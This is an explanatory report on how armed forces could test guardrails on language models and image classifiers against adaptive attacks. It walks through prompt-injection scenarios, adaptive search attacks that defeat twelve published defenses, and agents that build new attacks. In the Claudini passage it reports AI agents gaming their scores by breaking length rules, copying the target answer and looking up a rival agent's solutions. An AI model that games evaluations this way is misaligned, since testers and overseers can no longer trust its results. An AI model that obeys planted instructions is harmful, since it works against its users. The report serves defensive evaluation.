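Armies also buy language models, which answer questions, summarize documents and, when set up as agents, use tools such as email and databases. A guardrail is a prompt, filter, classifier or training method meant to stop a language model from following harmful or planted instructions. Most published guardrails that researchers have attacked adaptively have failed, although defenses that limit an agent's actions have done better so far.

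### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and guardrails

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its maker has forbidden, such as explain how to build a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads so that the model acts against its user's interests.

Suppose an army's logistics assistant reads messages from suppliers and can send emails. An enemy who takes over a supplier's account could write a message that makes the assistant email him the delivery schedule. The soldier using the assistant has done nothing wrong and may never notice.

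The army's vendor has several ways to prevent this. A prompting defense adds instructions, for example by repeating the soldier's request after each supplier's message. A training defense shows the model many attacks and teaches it to ignore them. A filter is a separate model that reads the input or output and blocks anything suspicious. A hidden check is a secret test that a prompt injection would probably disrupt. The vendor can also limit the agent's actions, for example by blocking all emails to addresses outside the army.

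### What defense ministries are buying

The US Defense Department offers its staff commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini was the first model available after the platform launched in December 2025, and that versions of ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026. More than 1.7 million people had used the platform by then, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The platform doesn't include Anthropic's Claude because Anthropic wanted contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose.

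France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI, which plans to adapt its models to defense data and run them on French infrastructure, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* reports that the ministry's own platform had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. That platform runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so an enemy who learned which model it runs could practice white-box attacks on their own copy.

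The American announcements cite one security credential, Impact Level 5, which allows a cloud service to hold controlled unclassified information. The credential covers how the service stores and processes data, and doesn't show whether a planted message could make a model misuse that data.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that guardrails on the commercial versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). Military versions may have different guardrails, which could hold up better or worse.

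An army may want a model that refuses less. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a contract document, obtained by Biddle, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says this was a draft clause that it rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. Whatever the final contract says, an army that wants few refusals still needs protection against prompt injection, because a prompt injection serves the enemy rather than the user. A test that combined jailbreaks and prompt injections into one score would hide this difference.

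Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says AI companies are responsible for safeguarding their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*), but an army still has to find out whether the safeguards work.

### The twelve-defense study

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published guardrails. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used four families of attack that repeat the same cycle: propose a text, score the result, keep the best candidates and revise them.

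The gradient attack estimates which changes to the text would help, and the team used it against only one defense. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes candidate texts, and the software adjusts the model's weights according to how well those texts score. The search attack also uses a language model to write candidates, but it keeps the weights fixed and prompts the model to improve on earlier attempts. The search attack could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario. The fourth family of attacks came from more than 500 people who entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

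Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an assistant with tools such as email, calendar and chat. The researchers selected 80 pairings of a user task with an attacker task. They compared their search attack with a fixed attack, a standard template from the benchmark. The table gives attack success rates. The AgentDojo results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model.

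| Defense | Kind of guardrail | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting, against jailbreaks | No figure | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training, against jailbreaks | No figure | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | No figure | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
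| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Near zero, per designers | Over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2 percent success rate for fixed attacks, so the gap between their figure and the adaptive result is even larger. The Data Sentinel figure is slightly different because it measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The rows also aren't a ranking of all twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test procedure, and those procedures differ.

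The training defenses failed because their designers had trained them on weak attacks or on attacks prepared in advance. Some adversarially trained image classifiers failed for the same reason.

A fixed attack can also make a guardrail look effective when it has done nothing. The AgentDojo template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a guardrail, although the search attack succeeded 75 percent of the time with no guardrail. A vendor could add any filter to that model, test it with the template, and truthfully report zero successful attacks. As with patch defenses, testers therefore need to run every attack with the guardrail off too.

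### The MELON comparison

MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with that request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the action probably came from planted text rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm.

MELON relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run. Nasr and colleagues first attacked it using search software that had no information about how the defense worked. On the model Llama-3.3-70B, the attack still succeeded 76 percent of the time, because the search happened to find texts that took effect only in the normal run. When they gave the software MELON's full design and code, success rose to 95 percent.

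The 19-point difference roughly measures how much protection the secret provided. It also shows what a vendor gains by withholding a design from testers. Without the design, testers would still have found the defense weak, but they would have reported a 24 percent chance of stopping an attack when the real chance was 5 percent.

### Which guardrails helped?

Some guardrails reduced the success of adaptive attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75 to 47 percent, and PIGuard cut it to 49 percent. Nasr and colleagues expect attacks with a larger budget to overcome these guardrails too. They also conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, which doesn't fit the Spotlighting result. But they ran the search only once per scenario and say results vary a lot between runs, so some of the reduction may be due to chance.

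PIGuard reduced the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 percent with no attack filter to 39 percent. With PromptGuard the model still completed 72 percent, but PromptGuard also had little effect on the fixed attack, which suggests that it rarely intervened. An army that compared only attack success rates would favor PIGuard without seeing that its logistics assistant now failed at most of its ordinary tasks.

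The guardrails also added little to the attacker's effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success with no guardrail, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios in which it succeeded.

Even so, Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

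A model can also resist most first attempts on its own. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. The attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time, so the observed 63 percent suggests that the model resists some attacks consistently. But if the same rates applied to the logistics assistant, an enemy who could send it a hundred messages would still have a better than even chance of success.

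### People against software

The human red-teaming contestants proposed texts one at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The organizers didn't tell them whether a defense was running. Together they produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Nasr and colleagues report that the contestants beat every challenge.

Contestants and search software both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The software succeeded in 69 percent of them, and the contestants as a group succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the contestants, since hundreds of them might try a scenario that the software attempted once. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the software. A single hired expert might therefore do no better than a good program, while a large and varied group finds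 attacks that both miss.

Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning mode on, 0.4 percent succeeded. Some published rates are 0.0 percent, which must be rounded down if, as claimed, contestants beat every challenge. The average over all submissions is a poor measure of the danger from a skilled attacker because it includes attempts by beginners and repeated submissions of the same text.

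The averages also can't be used to measure how well the defenses worked, because contestants chose which challenges to work on and how hard to try. Submissions against defended and undefended models therefore differed in more than the defense. In 17 of 30 comparisons between a defended and an undefended model, a larger share of submissions succeeded against the defended one, though the defenses probably didn't help the attackers.

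### Why text is harder to attack automatically than images

With images, simple programs such as PGD find attacks far better than people do. With text, people still often beat programs.

One reason is that text can't be changed by tiny amounts. An attacker can brighten a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no word one percent of the way from "truck" to "tank." A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient leads to numbers that don't match any word, so the attacker has to use the nearest real word. That may be the word he started with, much as the rounding filter returned a slightly darkened pixel to its old value. If it is a different word, the model's behavior may change in a way the gradient didn't predict.

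Gradient attacks on text therefore check many candidates at every step. Nasr and colleagues give the example of GCG, a well-known method that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimize a text of 20 word pieces.

Attackers who don't use gradients need a way to tell which failed attempt came closest, because an agent either sends the forbidden email or doesn't. The search attack used another language model to read the agent's response and rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

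A failed automatic attack is thus weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues recommend adding human attackers and giving them the details of every defense, though their contest did not provide those details for every defense.

### How automatic graders mislead

Testers run too many attacks to read every response, so they often use a program to determine which attacks succeeded. For jailbreaks, this program is usually another language model or a classifier that judges whether a response is harmful. It can make mistakes, and an attacker can fool it, as with any model.

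An attack that learns from a grader's scores may exploit the grader's errors instead of the guardrail's weaknesses. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, an attack succeeded if the model output a certain phrase. The attack software learned that repeating the phrase many times made the model likely to echo it, which raised the score without exposing a weakness in StruQ. The researchers therefore checked their attacks by hand.

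Graders can also miss successful attacks. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed jailbreak research and tested guardrails on two small models. They found that an agent's final response can be safe even when its planning, memory or tool use was not. For example, the logistics assistant might email the delivery schedule to the enemy and then give the soldier an accurate summary of his messages. A grader that reads only the summary would record the attack as a failure.

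When the model is an agent, testers can check its actions directly. AgentDojo does this with software, which is more reliable than having a model judge them. The software check still made errors in the human contest, and the organizers had people judge the appeals.

Counting broken responses in an attack's success rate can also make an incompetent agent look secure. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, note that weak models sometimes produce output that is neither a success nor a failure, such as repetitive text. If an attack on 100 cases gets 40 usable responses and succeeds in 20 of them, its success rate is 50 percent of the usable responses but only 20 percent of all cases.

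Checking only the reported successes by hand would catch failed attacks that the grader counted as successes, but not successful attacks that it missed. Testers should also read a random sample of the reported failures.

### Eight defenses for agents

Zhan and colleagues had already tested eight defenses against prompt injection: three detectors, four changes to the model's input, and additional training. They tested all eight on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six on an agent built on Llama3-8B, both small models to which the attacker had white-box access. Each of the 100 test cases included text planted to make the agent cause harm or steal data.

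Without defenses, ordinary attacks succeeded 56 percent of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9 percent on the Llama agent. Most defenses lowered these rates, in one case from 56 to 12 percent. But adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defense on both agents.

Against detectors, the attack had two goals at once, like the joint attacks on image detectors. One detector, a model trained to recognize planted instructions, flagged 61 percent of the ordinary attacks on each agent, but 1 percent of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10 percent of those on the Llama agent.

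These results show that the defenses could be broken, but not how much they helped. The baseline of 56 or 9 percent comes from ordinary attacks, and an optimized attack would probably succeed more often against an undefended agent too. Both models are also much smaller than the ones ministries are buying, and an enemy without a commercial model's weights couldn't run the same gradient attacks on it directly.

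### Limiting what an agent may do

All twelve guardrails in the study by Nasr and colleagues are meant either to make the model resist attacks or to detect them. Another approach is to assume that some attacks will fool the model and put fixed rules between the model and its tools. If those rules let the logistics assistant email only army addresses, a planted message can't make it send the delivery schedule directly to an outside account.

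Narisetty and colleagues compare this with how programmers dealt with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a form that should contain only data. Programmers solved the problem by fixing the structure of each command before adding the user's data, not by recognizing malicious commands. A language model has no boundary between instructions and data, because it receives both as one stream of text, so the boundary has to be outside the model.

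CaMeL, one of these defenses, labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, then checks the labels before the agent acts. It completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defenses out of their experiments because the researchers' attack was bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios. These defenses plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that text can't change the plan. Because this protection follows from the design, it is stronger evidence of security than a failed attack.

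Designs of this kind also rule out some useful work. An assistant that changes a delivery date based on a supplier's message has to let untrusted text influence its actions. The usual solution is to ask the user for approval, but a soldier who gets dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

Narisetty and colleagues argue that developers have tested most defenses that limit a model's actions mainly with fixed attacks, which had also made earlier guardrails look strong. In June 2026 they proposed a protocol for adaptive tests. The attacker knows the defense's rules and may optimize texts against them, disguise where data came from, trick the user into approving an action, or look for indirect leaks of information. Testers record successful attacks, completed tasks, approval requests and added computation.

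The first test was of Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes those rules and may loosen them as the agent works. The adaptive attack was designed to make the rule-writing model permit a harmful action. The agent itself ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives average attack success over three runs.

| AgentDojo setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
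|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly stopped most of the standard attacks. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence, because the adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They used one handwritten template without optimizing it, whereas the search attack on the twelve guardrails could revise its text through 800 queries. The workspace tests also provide no evidence about Progent, since the attack failed there without it.

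Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45 percent to 27 percent, and it required about 15 times as many language-model calls per task. The study has not gone through peer review, and it comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. LaunchSafe concludes that the result fits the idea that fixed rules are harder to beat than detectors but doesn't establish it. As a next step, it proposes testing an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow.

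Limits on actions also can't protect a user from false information. If an enemy plants text that makes the logistics assistant report an empty fuel depot as full, the assistant takes no forbidden action, but the soldier who reads its summary sends the trucks to the wrong place.

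## Who can build adaptive attacks, and can the work be automated?

An army that requires adaptive attacks has to find someone who can build them, and few people have published strong ones. Software can already tune and combine known attacks, but in the main published test on image defenses, it often failed before attacking because it couldn't get an unfamiliar defense to run.

### The skills

To attack the drone classifier, a tester has to read the vendor's code, get the defense running on his own computers with usable gradients, and design a loss function to suit it. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) count nine different loss functions in the attacks Tramèr and colleagues used to break thirteen defenses. An attack on the fielded system also takes someone who knows what the camera records from the air and which wrong label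 would do the most harm, and a specialist in loss functions may know neither.

Getting someone else's defense to run can be the slowest part of attacking it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had this problem when they built *AutoAdvExBench*, which measures whether language models can break image defenses on their own. They selected 211 papers with public code, but most of the code still didn't run after a few hours of manual work, usually because it needed outdated libraries or came without instructions. They ended up with 46 papers. An army's testers could lose weeks the same way if a vendor hands over source code that runs only on the vendor's machines.

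### How few people have done it

The same paper counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis broke, and cites five works as evidence, four of which have Nicholas Carlini as an author. He also worked on the 2018 study of nine defenses, the break of Sabre and the study of twelve guardrails. Carlini's own team chose those five citations, but he is also an author of all three papers that Zhang and colleagues cite in their short history of broken defenses.

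More people could probably do this work than have published it. According to Carlini and Rando's team, researchers don't usually think breaking a single defense is worth a paper, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more. Someone who could break one vendor's filter in a week might never appear in the literature. But an army looking for proven attackers has few to choose from, and few of them work for armies. Four researchers at Stanford, Google, Tübingen and MIT wrote the thirteen-defense study.

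### The 2020 claim

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated," because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. Their reasoning is a good argument against relying on one fixed attack, but it doesn't rule out software that chooses a different strategy for each defense. Yao and colleagues built such software within about a year.

Their program, Adaptive AutoAttack, builds adaptive attacks by combining known parts. It first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack. It tries BPDA everywhere in the network that it could apply, then tries removing layers, and keeps whichever change helps a standard attack most. Next it searches for an attack on that easier version, varying the method, the loss function and settings such as the number of steps. Every image it produces still has to fool the original model.

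To save time, the program tries 64 attacks on 100 images and keeps the best 16. It tries those on 200 images and keeps the best 4, then tries these on 400 images and keeps the best one. This takes 11,200 attempts in total, counting each attack on each image as one attempt, whereas trying all 64 attacks on 400 images would take 25,600. The program then repeats the search on the images that the best attack failed to turn into adversarial examples, until it has a sequence of three attacks.

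Yao and colleagues ran the program on 24 defended models and compared it with AutoAttack, to which they had added BPDA. On ten models, the program lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, it did about as well and was usually faster. The table shows accuracy under attack for some of the models, with each pixel changed by at most about 8/255.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Automated search | Best attack built by hand |
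|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that rejects low-confidence labels | 77.6% | 39.5%, or 26.9% with eight attacks in sequence | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Detector that overconfident labels set off | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Five leading adversarially trained models | 57–63% | 57–63% | No figure |

To test whether their program could find another way to attack k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues removed the kind of attack that Tramèr and colleagues had used by hand. The program found one, though the result was slightly weaker. This is the study's best evidence against the 2020 claim, because the program drew most of its parts from attacks people had already used on similar defenses, and this test withheld the one known to work.

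The program can also overestimate a model's robustness. On another version of k-Winners-Take-All, with a smaller limit on changes to the image, accuracy was 64.9 percent under AutoAttack and 63.6 percent under the attack found by the automated search. A tester might have taken the close agreement as confirmation that these figures were about right. When Yao and colleagues allowed up to 30 seconds per image for each attack, instead of the usual 3 or less, accuracy fell to 17.7 percent. Repeated runs on the same model varied little, so repeating the original search wouldn't have revealed that its time limit was too short. The longer search took 26 hours on one graphics processor, and running the resulting attack took another 38. Most of the other searches took between 40 minutes and 15 hours.

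Yao and colleagues claim to have automated only part of the work. Their program can't find an attack that needs a component it hasn't been given, and they expect people to keep inventing new components.

*Auto-ART* automates the easier job of screening a model for gradient masking, for instance by checking whether white-box and black-box results differ by more than a set amount, and then running standard attacks. It can show a tester that an attack needs adapting, but somebody still has to adapt it.

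### Language models that attack image defenses

Unlike a search program, a language-model agent could in principle read unfamiliar code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this on 51 versions of real defenses and 24 defenses from a self-study course, which teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyze. The agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change them. It succeeds if its attack cuts the model's accuracy by more than half.

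In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best group of agents broke 87 percent of the course defenses but only 37 percent of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79 percent of the course defenses and 30 percent of the real ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well on the course defenses, at 75 percent, but broke only 13 percent of the real ones. An army that tested attack software on exercises like the course defenses would learn little about how well it would work on a vendor's product.

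The earlier version of the paper records where one agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck. Of the 51 real defenses, it got 31 running in the required form, obtained gradients from 22, fooled 13 with a one-step attack and broke 11 with PGD. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had obtained gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. This weakness could matter more to militaries than to universities, because military software often stays in service for years.

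When the agent reached the last steps and the gradient pointed in a useless direction, it never worked out how to correct the gradient. Gradient masking causes this problem, and a buyer needs an expert for it more than for any other. Giving the agents a published paper describing a successful attack on the defense didn't help much.

The agents scored 37 percent, but some of the other 63 percent of defenses may not have been breakable. The set includes some adversarially trained models, and a good one might keep more than half its accuracy under any known attack. The success rule can also overstate what the agents achieved. An agent that cuts accuracy from 90 to 44 percent counts as having broken the defense, even if a better attack would cut it to zero, and an acceptance test needs the accuracy under the better attack.

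The attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in language model fees, and a run took 24 to 56 hours, apparently for all 75 defenses. At those prices, a buyer could try an agent on every delivered model and lose very little money when the agent failed.

These results come from models more than a year old. The project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no scores for 2026 models seem to be public. Newer models write and repair code much better, so 37 percent probably understates what agents could do today, though nobody has shown by how much.

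### Agents that write new attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) is a more recent study, but of attacks on language models. These attacks use gradients to find a short string of word pieces that makes the model give a chosen answer when added to a prompt. The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code and scores of 33 existing attack methods. The agent wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computing, studied the score and repeated the process about 100 times.

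One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that other systems can use as a filter. The best existing method got 48 percent of 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the filter. The agent's best methods got 75 percent past it in one run and 80 percent in another. The agent's figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each run's best method by its results on those same 40 requests, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the agent's methods and the existing one.

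The agent's other result is more useful to a tester. The agent developed attack methods on three small public models, using random word pieces as the target answer. The researchers then ran the best method on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, and it succeeded on all 50 test cases. The best existing method succeeded on 82 percent, even after a conventional program had tuned its settings. The attack only had to make the model print the word "Hacked," which is easier than making an AI agent send an email.

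Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published ideas. In one experiment, the agent's best loss was 0.12 when it started with the full library of 33 existing methods and 2.12 when it started with only one. This fits what Yao and colleagues had found with a much simpler program, and it suggests that a test team should maintain a good library of attacks.

The agents also cheated. Once Claude ran out of real improvements, it made the added string longer than the rules allowed and searched for random numbers that happened to work, which improved its score on the practice request but not on new ones. Within eight attempts, an agent running on GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target answer into its starting text. In another run it looked up a competing agent's solutions, and the researchers had to stop it. A tester who accepted such scores unchecked could fail a sound product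 because of an attack that the threat model doesn't allow.

*Claudini* argues that every new defense should, as a minimum, survive this kind of automated attack. That seems right for a language model whose weights the testers have. Assuming the result carries over to the drone classifier would be too optimistic, because *Claudini*'s agents started with working code, a library of attacks and a score that showed every small improvement. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* mostly failed before reaching that point.

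Testers can also automate attacks on agents without using gradients. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically generates and improves planted instructions. Five defenses had stopped nearly all of the standard fixed attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but *AutoDojo* got past every defense except Progent. This is better evidence for Progent than LaunchSafe's test with a handwritten template, because *AutoDojo* could revise its attacks.

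Such software may still have no information about the defense. *PIPETTE* (2026) therefore separates "iterative-adaptive" attacks, which revise a text after each response, from "defense-adaptive" ones. The search attack on MELON succeeded more often once its software had the defense's design, so the difference matters to a buyer. Human contestants also beat guardrails in scenarios where the software had failed, so a buyer of a language model needs human testers as well.

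### Who could do the testing?

No candidate combines skill, independence, security clearance and enough staff.

| Tester | Skill | Independence from the vendor | Clearance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test agencies | Know sensors and missions; less practice in attacking AI | High | Yes | Many other systems to test |
| SABER teams | AI, cyber and physical attacks | Mixed, since arms makers take part | Likely for most | A small research program |
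| Service laboratories | Researchers in the field | High, unless they helped design the defense | Yes | Research comes first |
| National AI security institutes | Strongest on language models | High | Some staff | Shared with civilian work |
| Contractors | Varies widely | May compete with the vendor or work for it | Often | Grows with the budget |
| Universities | Have published many of the best attacks | Usually high | Rarely | A few specialists each |
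| Vendor | Knows the defense best | None | Yes, for its own product | Whatever it chooses to pay for |

Commercial laboratories that governments license to evaluate security products are a further possibility.

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) issued *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals to build an AI red team that can serve as a model for others. The program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that no well-developed capability exists for assessing the weaknesses of AI systems already on the battlefield. DARPA adds that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, so the real risk remains largely unknown.

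SABER brings together the needed skills by combining several contractors into one team. According to DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a group that knows only offensive cyber techniques could compete for a place, because others would bring the physical attacks. The team will face a ground vehicle with color cameras and lidar, and a drone with color and thermal cameras. It must consider effects on several sensors. DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows about each system. That could show how much knowing the design helps an attack, which almost nobody has measured on military equipment.

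SABER is a small program. BAE Systems, a large arms maker, received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract for $4 million in May 2026, and GovContractFinder (2026), a site that lists federal contracts, shows another award of $4.7 million. These three awards total about $12.6 million. SABER's contractors are still developing their tools, so a program manager with a delivery due this year can't count on them, but could hire people from SABER later. An arms maker that runs the attacks has a reason to make a competitor's product look weak or a partner's product look strong.

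In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently reviews tests, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The order left fewer people to notice when a program's attack is too weak. It had little effect on the number of people who can build attacks, because the office doesn't normally build them.

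National institutes could supply some of the missing testers for language models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, and the White House asked DARPA in its AI plan to work with CAISI on adversarial robustness. The resulting program, AI Forge, will not supply testers for a particular contract, and DARPA (2026) describes it as foundational research that complements the work of AI companies.

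### The Pentagon's evaluation harness

The Pentagon is also trying to buy some of this capacity as software. On March 11, 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for an "evaluation harness" that could test any vendor's AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) quotes the notice, which calls the project MYSTIC DEPOT. The harness must work on classified networks with no outside connection and support automated red-teaming, "including the execution of adversarial prompts and attack patterns."

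Software could satisfy those words by replaying a stored list of prompts, which is a fixed attack. But the notice also asks for benchmarks that resist gaming, and a vendor can game a stored list by training on it. The harness must also give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors," according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). The easiest way to meet that requirement is to run identical attacks on every product. Adaptive attacks differ from one product to the next, so the fair equivalent would be to give attackers the same time, computing and access for each.

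A harness on a closed network couldn't call a commercial model over the internet. *Claudini* suggests that an army could instead run the attacking agent on its own computers, using a model with public weights. One such model, Kimi K2.6, wrote attacks about as strong as those of Claude Opus 4.6, but the other open-weight model in the study did much worse. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, which may rule it out for some armies.

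The same study's results could partly ease the shortage of cleared experts. Its attack methods worked on a model the agent had not seen during development. University researchers could develop an attack on an unclassified copy of the drone's filter, using commercial aerial photographs, and cleared testers could then run it on the real classifier. The testers would still need the real model's gradients, and at least one of them would have to be able to recognize and repair a failed attack.

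## What must a vendor disclose to government testers?

Testers who can build an adaptive attack still need material from the vendor. To attack the drone classifier, they need the filter's code, the classifier's weights and a way to compute gradients through both. American rules give military testers a claim to some of this, but what the vendor must hand over depends on the contract.

### The American manual

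The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are. It used to consist mostly of firing weapons at targets, but for AI-enabled systems it must now include evasion and other counter-AI techniques. The manual defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system, which clearly covers adversarial examples.

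The manual's glossary defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, but security researchers use the word for stealing a model by studying its answers. A contract that borrows the manual's list of attacks should supply its own definitions.

The program manager must ensure that testers can get the training data and the model's technical specifications, and that the test team has the trained models and data rights it needs to evaluate performance. The test organizations also advise the program manager on contract terms, including access to model architectures, trained parameters, training methods and the developer's computing environment, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's performance results.

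A vendor could satisfy all this and still leave testers unable to attack the defense. The manual defines an AI model as a component that implements AI technology. The vendor might argue that a filter that rounds pixels doesn't implement AI technology, so the terms on access to models don't cover it. Testers also need less information to check a vendor's accuracy figure than to build an attack, since they only have to run the finished program on labeled images.

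The manual also never requires an attack designed for the particular defense, so testers could replay a stored set of adversarial images and report that they had included evasion. It doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It covers the drone classifier but not the logistics assistant.

Operational and live-fire testers must keep pace with the model's development, but the manual doesn't govern developmental testing, the stage best suited to adaptive attacks. The Pentagon's guidebooks on AI and autonomy advise program managers on that stage but aren't binding.

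### Guidance since 2024, and in other countries

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cites a Government Accountability Office finding that no AI-specific guidance existed for buying major systems with embedded AI. It concludes that program managers will need to take special care to obtain data and models under the standard contract rules. It recommends involving testers before the government asks for bids, so that vendors know early what they will have to share.

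The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) tells testers to expect that vendors may call important data proprietary and refuse to share it. It recommends test cases that include adversarial attacks, but acknowledges that few proven techniques exist for testing vulnerability to them. The guidebook covers only systems that act physically on their own, so it leaves out decision aids that don't. It applies to a classifier that steers a drone, but probably not to the same classifier when it labels pictures for a crew.

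*War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports a newer manual on cyber testing. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems had described the new vulnerabilities that AI may introduce as primarily a cyber matter. That description fits the drone classifier poorly, because an enemy can attack it by painting a tank, without breaking into any software.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) has four test frameworks, which cover the model itself, its integration with other systems, its human users and operational testing. The model framework includes the underlying data and algorithms, so an adaptive attack would naturally belong there. A related checklist, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, includes a question about whether anyone has tested the system's robustness to adversarial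 attack. A program manager could truthfully answer yes after running PGD with its default settings.

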